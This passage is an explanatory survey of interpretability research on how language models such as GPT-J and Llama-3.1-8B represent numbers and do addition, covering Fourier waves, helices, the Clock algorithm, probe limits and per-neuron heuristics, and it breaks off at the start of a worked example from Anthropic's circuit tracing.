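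The researchers then removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of attention, the MLPs, or both. The cutoff was a period of about 10, so the wave for the last digit counted as short. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

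When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the correct last digit. When they removed the short waves from attention, the answers were off by less than 6. They conclude from these errors that the MLPs estimate the size of the answer while attention computes its remainders. This split may be specific to the fine-tuned GPT-2 they studied. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* traces much of the sum, including its short waves, to neurons in a single MLP.

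The waves came from the original training on text. When the researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random starting values, it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained model's token vectors and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, observed that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, it tends to get one digit wrong, often not the last. Its wrong answers therefore share most digits with the right one but often aren't close to it in value. This led them to train a separate probe for each digit, which maps the residual stream to a point on a circle with ten positions. The probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, which tokenizes numbers one digit at a time. Probes for most other bases succeeded less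 than 20% of the time, and a single circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether Llama uses these circles. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the part of the vector along one probe's two directions, which should change the tens digit from 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. Llama gave the exact intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to it. A similar edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the circles do matter. But the researchers had to multiply the reversed part by 19 to get these results, and they suspect that the model also stores the number in other ways.

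On a circle for the tens digit, 30 to 39 share one position and 40 is 36° further on, whereas on a wave with period 100 every number has its own position, 3.6° from the next. Heuristic types raise a similar question on a larger scale, because they also divide something that may be continuous into discrete steps. The probes cannot distinguish the circle from the wave, because a model that had only the wave would also pass the test for the tens digit, as long as there was little noise. Within one group of ten, the wave's angles spread over 32.4°, so a probe that outputs the middle of each group is never off by more than 16.2°. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so any error below 18° still rounds to the right digit.

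### The helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* combines the circles with a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers mostly analyzed GPT-J because its MLPs are simpler.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. From 0 to 99, the vectors' position along their direction of greatest variation also increased almost steadily with the number. At 100 it jumped, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region of the space. The helix therefore describes operands from 0 to 99, while Nikankin and colleagues identified their neurons using operands up to 300.

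A point that moves round a circle and along a line at the same time traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. The formula extends this to several circles that share one line:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$, and $B(a)$ is a short list of numbers computed from $a$ alone. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the list has nine entries, one of which is always zero because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. The matrix $C$ comes from the model, and each of its columns is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one entry of $B(a)$. The researchers included period 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because the number system has base 10, so the fit assumes some of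 the decimal structure.

To find $C$, they collected the vectors for all values of $a$ at a given layer and reduced them to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predict the reduced vectors from $B(a)$, and reversed the PCA step to turn the coefficients into directions in the full residual stream.

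To test the fit by activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first operand, such as 12 + 25, and replaced the vector for 12 with the helix's prediction for 37. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the logit of 62 should rise. They compared this rise with those from four other replacements: the real vector for 37, its nine main PCA components, the helix without the line, and a polynomial with nine powers of $a$. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

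| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of $a$ on division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

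For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 74% for PCA with the same number of dimensions. The circles account for most of this effect, since leaving out the line reduces it by only 0.38.

Further checks support the result. The helix still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

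The helix does worse than PCA on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On the division task, a plain polynomial does exactly as well as the helix, perhaps because the rounded answer depends mainly on the size of $a$. The equation result is more puzzling, because the answer is $a$, yet the helix, which is supposed to identify $a$, recovers only 68% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the vectors probably contain structure that the helix misses. Their case that the model uses the helix is strong for addition and for subtracting a constant, but much weaker for multiplication and division.

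GPT-J's number vectors also lie along a line, but position on that line is too imprecise for reliable addition. The researchers fitted a straight line to the vectors, and it explained 99.7% of the variation they measured. When they added by position on this line and took the nearest number as the answer, they were right less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time. A circle with a short period tolerates small errors that would be enough to reach the next number on a line.

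### The Clock account of addition

When numbers are represented as positions on a circle, addition becomes rotation. On the 10-mark clock, 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2, the last digit of 62. On the 100-mark clock, 133.2° plus 90° gives 223.2°, the position of 62. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this method in 2023 in a one-layer model trained on modular addition, and other researchers later named it the Clock algorithm. A single clock would be imprecise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that if the right answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. The small model therefore ran several clocks at different speeds and added up their scores.

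Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does something similar in four steps:

1. The vectors at the two operand tokens contain the helices of $a$ and $b$.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of $a + b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

For the second step, they patched attention heads in groups. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of the twenty mainly copy operand helices, five write the helix of the sum directly to the output, and four do some of both.

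The evidence for the last two steps comes from replacing each MLP's output with the closest fit that uses only the helix of the sum, and measuring how much of the MLP's effect survived. The surviving share rose steadily from MLP 14 to MLP 18, and most of these MLPs' effect passed through later components. From layer 19, the fit became worse and more of the effect went straight to the logits. At some layers, the nine-entry helix of $a + b$ reproduced the last token's vector better than 27 PCA components.

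What the account lacks is the calculation in the middle. Turning two positions on a circle into the position of their sum requires an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

with the angles for one period written as $a$ and $b$. The right-hand side contains products, and a GPT-J neuron does not multiply two inputs. It applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum. Several such neurons could approximate a product, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step, and they say so. Small models trained on modular addition have at least one other way to combine the circles, which researchers call the Pizza algorithm.

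A helix of the sum is therefore weaker evidence for the Clock than it may seem. Any model that adds correctly must at some point represent the sum, and if it represents numbers as helices, it will probably represent the sum as one too. Many separate neurons, each following its own rule of thumb, might produce the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless take the helix of the sum in all three models as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock.

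The helix of the sum also fits less well in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models and a close relative of the one whose neurons Nikankin and colleagues sorted. Llama's operands fit the helix well, but the helix of the sum recovers less of the effect at the last token than it does in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs are the reason. A gated neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so it can form a product such as $\cos a \cos b$ directly, and perhaps other combinations that GPT-J lacks.

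*Arithmetic in the Wild* later strengthened the case for waves in Llama. It trained probes on ordinary additions to find the directions of the sum's sines and cosines, and reliably found six periods: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It then used these directions to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?" the sum is 4 + 3 = 7, or July. Setting the waves to the angles for 6 should change the answer to June, and such shifts generally worked. Llama evidently adds months on base-10 circles and then converts the result to a month, although a circle with 12 positions would suit the task better.

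However, the edits needed circles ten times their normal size, so these waves alone may not be enough to override the rest of the model. The experiment also starts from the finished sum, so it shows that Llama uses the waves of the sum, but not whether it computes them by the trigonometric identity.

### Peaks that cannot be read

Much of this research begins with a peak in a Fourier spectrum, but such a peak can depend on details of the analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a prominent peak at period 2 in GPT-J when they used the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but it disappeared when they added one more number. With 361 numbers, none of the waves in the transform has a period of exactly 2.

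Fu and colleagues found that a network's number vectors can have periodic peaks even when linear probes can't read remainders from them. They trained several kinds of network, each with a few hundred million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. One was a transformer, the kind of model discussed so far, and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text step by step and has no attention. Both developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in their number vectors, and the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. The researchers then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its vector and scored them with Cohen's kappa, which puts chance at 0 and perfect accuracy at 100, much like the rescaled matching score suggested earlier. For remainders on division by 10, the transformer scored 85, which corresponds to 87% correct answers. The LSTM scored at chance for every divisor.

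A theorem explains how this can happen. Let $e(n)$ be the vector for the number $n$, with $N$ numbers in all, and define

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\left\lVert \sum_n e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n) \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert \sum_n e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n) \right\rVert^2\right)$$

$$\Phi_T = P\left(\tfrac{1}{T}\right) + P\left(\tfrac{2}{T}\right) + \cdots + P\left(\tfrac{T-1}{T}\right)$$

$P(\nu)$ is the power of the wave with frequency $\nu$ (one divided by its period), and $\Phi_T$ is the total power of all waves that repeat every $T$ numbers. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can read remainders on division by $T$ better than chance. But $\Phi_T$ can be arbitrarily large even when the best linear probe barely beats chance.

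The proof constructs an example in which each vector is a single number:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

With $T = 10$, $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, this is just $n$, a number line. The numbers ending in 7 have a different average position from those ending in 6, so $\Phi_{10}$ is positive, and stretching the line can make $\Phi_{10}$ arbitrarily large. But a linear classifier for ten digits can only cut the line into ten stretches, and each long stretch contains every last digit about equally often. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the classifier gets at most 10.9% of last digits right.

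On a plain number line, the power at period 10 does not stand out from that of neighbouring periods, so this example has no visible peak. Noise can also make individual digits hard to read even when the peak is clear. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each number from 0 to 999 sits at the mark for its last digit on a 10-mark circle of radius 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 in both directions. The Fourier transform adds up all 1,000 numbers, so most of the noise cancels, and the power at period 10 is nearly 30 times the background. But anyone reading the last digit of a single number from its position will be right only about 15% of the time.

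Something like this happened in the LSTM. Fu and colleagues compared the differences between the average vectors of the ten digits with the scatter among the vectors of numbers that share a digit. The scatter was very uneven and was large in the directions that separate the digits. When they added residual connections, so that each layer adds to its input as in a transformer, the LSTM's score for last digits rose from chance to 39.

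In one experiment, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn so that each number kept its overall frequency. A transformer trained on this text still developed the usual peaks, even though the numbers were now unrelated to the words around them, but its probes performed no better than chance. The peaks can therefore result from how often people write each number alone.

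Despite these results, the case for waves still stands in the models that arithmetic studies use. In Llama-3-8B, probes read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 from the token vectors with scores that round to 100. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes built from sine waves on six models from three families, using numbers in ordinary sentences. In most layers, the probes identified more than 90% of numbers that they had not seen in training. The researchers also corrected up to 30% of the models' multiplication errors and up to 42% of their division errors by pushing activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer. This shows that the models can use such a code, but it is weaker evidence about why they made the errors, because the researchers had to know the right answer to correct them.

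Remainders can also be readable when their period is not among the tallest peaks in a spectrum. In Llama-3-8B, remainders on division by 3 are almost perfectly readable, with a score of 99.8, although none of the studies above lists 3 among the main periods. Remainders on division by 7 are at chance in the same model but reach 84 in DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times larger, and a list of the tallest peaks would not have predicted this result either.

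*Convergent Evolution* shares four of its five authors with the 2024 paper on GPT-2, and it lists that paper among those that inferred too much from spectra. The 2024 paper's filtering experiments are stronger evidence than its plots, because removing the waves changed the model's answers in the expected way. A peak in a spectrum shows only that numbers with the same remainder differ on average from the others. A probe is needed to show that the remainder can be read for individual numbers, and an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

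The relevant standard for sorting neurons is whether a linear probe could read the feature, because a neuron compares the residual stream with fixed vectors and so has the same limits as a linear probe. A neuron can respond to numbers ending in 7 only if those numbers lie further along some direction in the stream than all other numbers do. The presence of a wave with period 10 somewhere in the stream does not guarantee such a direction.

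## How waves can produce the range, modulo and digit types

A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates. If the stream represents numbers as waves, the input must also be a sum of waves, and the neuron's operand map should show them. Researchers can therefore compare the waves with the heuristic types one neuron at a time.

### Fitting waves to single neurons

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* models the input of a GPT-J neuron, $k \cdot x$, before the nonlinear function $\sigma$ changes it. At the equals sign, the stream is roughly a sum of the helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, so $k \cdot x$ is a weighted sum of their entries. A sine and a cosine with the same period always combine into one shifted wave, which leaves

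$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t}\left[\,c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}\,(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right]$$

where $t$ stands in turn for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and $T$ for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each $c_t$ is the slope of a straight line, each $c_{T,t}$ is the height of a wave, and each $d_{T,t}$ is the position of its peak. On the operand map, waves of $a$ appear as vertical stripes, waves of $b$ as horizontal stripes and waves of the sum as falling diagonals. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for a map with 10,000 cells.

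Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching to find the 4,587 neurons that matter most for addition, which are 1% of GPT-J's neurons. With every other neuron fixed at its average activation, the model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. They then fitted the formula to each of these 4,587 neurons and replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones. The model performed roughly 75% as well with the fitted inputs as with the real ones. The formula also tended to fit better for neurons that had more effect on the answer.

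That is good evidence that waves make up most of these neurons' input. It doesn't show whether the missing quarter comes from small errors in most neurons or large errors in a few. The neurons' outputs are less regular than their inputs. A neuron whose main input is a wave of the sum with period 10 often promotes answer tokens in a pattern with period 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found these patterns too complex to describe with simple trigonometric functions.

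Small models trained on arithmetic alone can match the ideal wave more closely. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots the inputs of one neuron in a small transformer for every pair of operands, and the plot matches a theoretical two-dimensional wave almost perfectly.

### One family of waves, several type names

To see which labels waves would earn, imagine neurons whose contribution to the answer is a perfect wave of the sum $s = a + b$:

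$$f(s) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (s - p)}{T}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the position of one peak. These neurons are constructed examples, not neurons measured in a model. The scores below come from applying the matching rule to them, with operands from 0 to 300 and the usual threshold of 0.6.

| Period | Peaks at | Best-matching rule | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Even sums | Result is even | 1.00 | Modulo |
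| 5 | 2, 7, 12, ... | Result leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 | 1.00 | Modulo |
| 10 | 7, 17, 27, ... | Result ends in 7 | 1.00 | Digit pattern |
| 20 | 7, 27, 47, ... | Result ends in 7 | 0.50 | None |
| 50 | 4.5, 54.5, 104.5, ... | Result has 5 in the tens place | 0.50 | None |
| 100 | 54.5, 154.5, 254.5, ... | Result has 5 in the tens place | 1.00 | Digit pattern |

Only the formula's period and peak change from row to row. Periods 2 and 5 count as modulo types, and 10 and 100 count as digit patterns. Periods 20 and 50 have no type because no rule in the list repeats every 20 or 50 numbers.

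The neuron with period 10 also gets the label "result is odd". The sums in its top half end in 7, 6, 8, 5 or 9, and three of those five digits are odd, so its score for this label is 0.6, just enough to pass.

A neuron can get a perfect score without detecting its digit sharply. The wave with period 10 still has 81% of its full height at sums ending in 6 or 8. The neuron's nonlinear function could make the response sharper. If another part of the input subtracts a constant, so that only values above 85% of the peak remain positive, the neuron will respond almost exclusively to sums ending in 7. The matching rule gives the same label with or without this sharpening because it uses only the ranking of the prompts.

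Shifting a wave's peak can remove a label without changing the wave's shape. A wave with period 100 counts as a detector for 5 in the tens place if its peak lies between 50 and 59. With a peak at 59.5, the top tenth of its prompts has sums from 55 to 64, 155 to 164 and so on. The wave then scores 0.5 for both 5 and 6 in the tens place, and gets neither label.

Range labels need something that separates 254 from 154 and 354, which a wave with period 100 treats alike. One way is to add a much slower wave that favours a single peak:

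$$f(s) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-254.5)}{100}\right) + A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-254.5)}{1000}\right)$$

The number $A$ sets the strength of the slow wave. As it grows, the neuron moves from one type to another:

| Strength $A$ | Score for 5 in the tens place | Score for 240 to 270 | Labels from these two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | Digit pattern |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 | Digit pattern |
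| 1 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Digit pattern and range |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.90 | Range |

The neuron changes gradually between these rows, and the jumps in the last column come from the threshold. With $A = 1$, the constructed neuron has two of the three labels that Nikankin and colleagues' procedure gives to the real neuron 31,9208, which promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. One would expect a mixture of a fast and a slow wave to produce that neuron's odd combination of a range and a tens digit, although other functions could produce it too.

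This also fits what Zhou and colleagues found in their fine-tuned GPT-2, where long waves gave the approximate size of the answer and short waves gave its remainders. Range labels would then come mostly from long waves, and modulo and last-digit labels mostly from short ones.

Llama's signed activations add a complication, because result labels depend on each activation multiplied by the right answer's logit. Suppose that the activations and the logits are both waves with the same period and the same peaks, swinging evenly above and below zero. Their product is

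$$\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \cos 2\theta)$$

which has half the original period. A neuron with period 10 and peaks at 7 would then help sums ending in 2 as much as those ending in 7, because on the former it subtracts a vector that counts against them. It would get a modulo-5 label in place of the last-digit one. A neuron with period 20 would gain a last-digit label, and one with period 2 would help every sum equally and get no label. If the logits are not evenly balanced around zero, the effect is weaker.

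### From waves of the operands to a wave of the sum

These examples start from a wave of the sum, which the model has to build from separate waves of $a$ and $b$. Writing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the operands' angles on one circle, the identity from the previous section is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 6 + 8 and period 10, the angles are 216° and 288°. The product of the cosines is -0.25 and the product of the sines is 0.56, so the right-hand side is -0.25 - 0.56 = -0.81. This is the cosine of 144°, the angle for 4, which is the last digit of 14.

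*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the identity as a pattern of multiplications and additions that a model can encode in the weights of its MLP. The MLP's nonlinear part has to produce the products of two inputs, and gated and plain neurons use it in different ways.

A gated neuron already multiplies two readings of the stream. If its gate reads $\cos\alpha$ and its other vector reads $\cos\beta$, the activation is almost the product that the identity needs. The function $\sigma$ gets in the way by shrinking negative values, but a second neuron can repair this by reading the same two waves with their signs reversed. Llama's $\sigma$ has the property that $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$, so the two neurons together give

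$$\sigma(\cos\alpha)\cos\beta + \sigma(-\cos\alpha)(-\cos\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta$$

Two more neurons can do the same for the sines and write their result with a minus sign. So in principle, four gated neurons can compute the cosine of the sum exactly, and another four can compute the sine of the sum.

Plain neurons, like those in GPT-J, can reach the same result by averaging. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a derivation for a two-layer network that adds numbers modulo a prime. Its neurons use the simplest common nonlinear function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The input of each neuron is a wave of $a$ plus a wave of $b$, which can be rewritten as a product:

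$$\cos\alpha + \cos\beta = 2\cos\left(\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)$$

The first factor contains the sum, but at half its angle. When many neurons have peaks spread evenly around the circle, ReLU and the averaging remove the second factor and turn the first into its absolute value. Taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the wave upwards, so the wave repeats twice as often, and the half angle becomes the full angle $\alpha+\beta$. If each neuron then promotes answers in a wave whose peak matches its own input, the average score of a candidate answer $c$ is

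$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi w\,(c-a-b)}{P}\right)$$

where $P$ is the prime and $w$ is the wave's frequency. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

A single neuron of this kind also produces waves of $a$ alone and $b$ alone, which cancel only across the group, so its map is messier than the diagonals of the finished sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a related finding by Yip and colleagues that the MLP in some small transformers approximates an integral to double an angle. It is not known whether GPT-J does anything similar, but the derivation shows that an MLP without a gate can compute the sum this way.

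### The 28 addition neurons of Llama-3.1-8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives the most detailed account of such neurons in a language model trained on ordinary text. Its researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B about months ("What month is six months after August?"), weekdays and hours, and also gave it plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. To find where the model combines the two inputs, they searched each layer for a few directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by swapping only the part of the vector along them between two prompts and checking whether the answer changed as if only that variable had changed.

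Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps of the starting month, weekday or hour succeeded more than 93% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, and the directions for the answer worked instead. The researchers also transferred the answer directions between tasks. Transferring them from "6 + 8 =" to a question about months tended to produce February, the month that 14 corresponds to. Transferring them from a question about six months after August to an addition prompt produced 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months to addition produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high.

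In this MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, have value vectors that point mainly along the answer directions for addition. The cutoff was set by eye. By the same measure, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
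| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

Reversing the signs does more damage than removing the neurons, as one would expect from waves. Reversing a wave shifts it by half a period, so the period-10 neurons now indicate a last digit that is off by 5.

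The results mostly held for other wordings. An exception was a question about the time of a flight, which the unchanged model answered correctly 39% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20% with only the 28 neurons active in the layer and to 23% with them set to zero, so the rest of the layer also matters for this wording.

#### Clusters by period

Each neuron's average activation varies periodically with the sum, and the 28 neurons fall into separate clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two neurons have period 2, six have period 5 and at least two have period 100. Most of the others have periods 10, 20 or 50.

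The neurons' weights show the same clusters. Each value vector lies mainly in the plane of the sine and cosine with the same period as the neuron's activation. Value vectors from different clusters are at right angles to each other, and an automatic grouping based only on the angles between them recovers the clusters. Some of this is expected because the researchers selected neurons that write to the answer directions, which overlap with the waves. But the selection would also have accepted neurons that write to several periods at once.

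The neurons in a cluster work together. For example, each of the six period-5 neurons adds an arrow to the same plane. The length of each arrow depends on the prompt, and together the six arrows point to roughly the right remainder. For four hours after 18:00, the clusters with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to the position of 22 on their own circle, while the neurons with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive.

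The constructed examples suggest that the matching rule would classify the clusters with periods 2 and 5 as modulo types and those with periods 10 and 100 as digit patterns, but would assign no type to pure waves with periods 20 and 50, even though the neurons belong to the same mechanism.

The two parity neurons show how a label can miss what a neuron does. One responds to an even number plus an odd one, and the other only to two even numbers. They write in opposite directions, and setting just these two to zero moves probability from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. An ideal neuron for two even operands combines three waves with period 2:

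$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bigl(1 + \cos\pi a + \cos\pi b + \cos\pi(a+b)\bigr)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when both operands are even and 0 otherwise. With ties broken at random, it scores about 0.67 on "first operand is even", "second operand is even" and "result is even". It would get all three labels, but none of them specifies that both operands must be even.

#### Do the neurons multiply?

In 17 of the 28 neurons for questions about hours, each part of the gated formula responds to a different input. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the other vector responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The cosine identity needs this arrangement, and the researchers suggest that it lets the model combine the two inputs through the formula's multiplication.

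In plain addition, however, both parts of every neuron respond to both operands. The swaps also worked less well there. Swapping one operand just before the MLP succeeded only 62% to 64% of the time, so the two numbers may already be partly combined by that point. The evidence for multiplication is thus weakest on the sums used in the studies of heuristic types. A neuron with mixed inputs could still contribute to the identity, because the product of two mixtures contains the needed terms, along with others that must cancel.

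The account has other gaps. When only the 28 neurons were active in the layer, most new errors in addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Even with the circles enlarged tenfold, changing the model's answers through the waves mostly failed for "three months after January", though it worked well for "seven months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account written for the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this steering as proof that the model uses the circles, but a footnote says the enlarged circles leave the story "compelling, but incomplete". The ablations are stronger evidence that the 28 neurons matter in normal use, because setting them to zero does not involve enlarging anything.

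### Patterns that need more than a few waves

Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic, because many other features and heuristics contribute across the four operations. They also write that some of the heuristics rely on Fourier features. The Fourier and heuristic accounts therefore disagree less than the quotation suggests, since a neuron can follow a heuristic and compute it from waves. It is still unclear how much of the sorting into heuristic types can be explained by waves.

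Any combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 repeats every 100 numbers, even after a nonlinear function is applied, so it has the same value at 37 and 137. Of the eleven moduli on Nikankin and colleagues' list, only 2, 4 and 5 divide 100. The other eight (3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13 and 15) give 37 and 137 different remainders. A straight line can separate small numbers from large ones, but it does not help with remainders. The multiplication neuron with three labels for divisibility by 13 must therefore use something else, either another wave or stored facts about particular numbers.

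Isolated patches and grids of dots are easier to explain. The input formula only adds bands together, but the sum is highest where the bands cross, and the nonlinear function can remove the rest. For example, if one wave peaks when the first operand ends in 6 and another peaks when the second ends in 9, their sum is 2 at the matching pairs and at most 1.81 elsewhere. A cutoff at 1.9 leaves a regular grid of dots, which is the pattern of a lookup-table feature.

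The identical-operands type is harder to produce because it needs a narrow ridge along the line $a = b$, and the formula for addition has no waves of $a - b$. A gated neuron could supply one, because the product $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$ contains the cosines of both the sum and the difference. But a wave with period 100 would have the same value for 226 - 226 and 226 - 126, so the neuron would also need some information about size.

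Multiplication and division fit the wave account worst, because a few evenly spaced stripes cannot reproduce the curves of equal products or the wedges of equal quotients across the whole map. There is also little evidence from fitted waves for these two operations, since Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted neurons only for addition and the 28 neurons come from tasks that involve adding.

Even for addition, the best wave fits and the best-known type labels come from different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to neurons in GPT-J. They note that some Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' work have patterns unlike any they saw, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

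*Modular Arithmetic* suggests another way, besides waves, to connect the types with a more systematic calculation. Heuristic neurons may be rough, single-neuron versions of steps in separate circuits for each digit. Its example is a neuron in layer 19 that belongs to the circuit for the last digit and responds to even results. A wave with period 2 would describe this neuron equally well, because the last digit determines parity in either account. The researchers call this analysis small and preliminary. Separating the two explanations would require neurons for the tens digit, because a digit circuit predicts a jump between 59 and 60, while a wave with period 100 predicts a gradual change.

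## Lookup-table features and neurons for single digits

Nikankin and colleagues based their list of types on operand maps, and another team might have listed different types. Researchers at Anthropic studied addition with another method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to many tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. The researchers found units for approximate size and for last digits, much like the range and digit-pattern types. They also found lookup-table features, which respond to a specific combination of operand properties and have no counterpart on Nikankin and colleagues' list.

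### Features instead of neurons

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. These units are the features. Like a neuron, a feature compares the residual stream with a fixed vector:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

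Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, each row of $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is one feature's fixed vector, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder then imitates the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ with

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$, so a feature can write to its own layer and every later one, with a different vector for each. A neuron has only one value vector and writes only to its own layer. Training penalizes both the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output and the number and strength of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

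Features differ from neurons mainly because they belong to an imitation of the model rather than to the model itself. The imitation has a normalised error of 21.7% for Haiku, and it could produce the right output by a different method than the model uses. Researchers therefore have to check each finding by changing activations in the original model.

The researchers draw a graph of the features active on a single prompt and the connections between them. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times a weight that links it to the second. They remove the weak parts of the graph and group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples, which include addition, are success cases.

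### Adding 36 and 59

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". At the equals sign, the graph splits into two main paths (the full diagram also has a path of medium precision):

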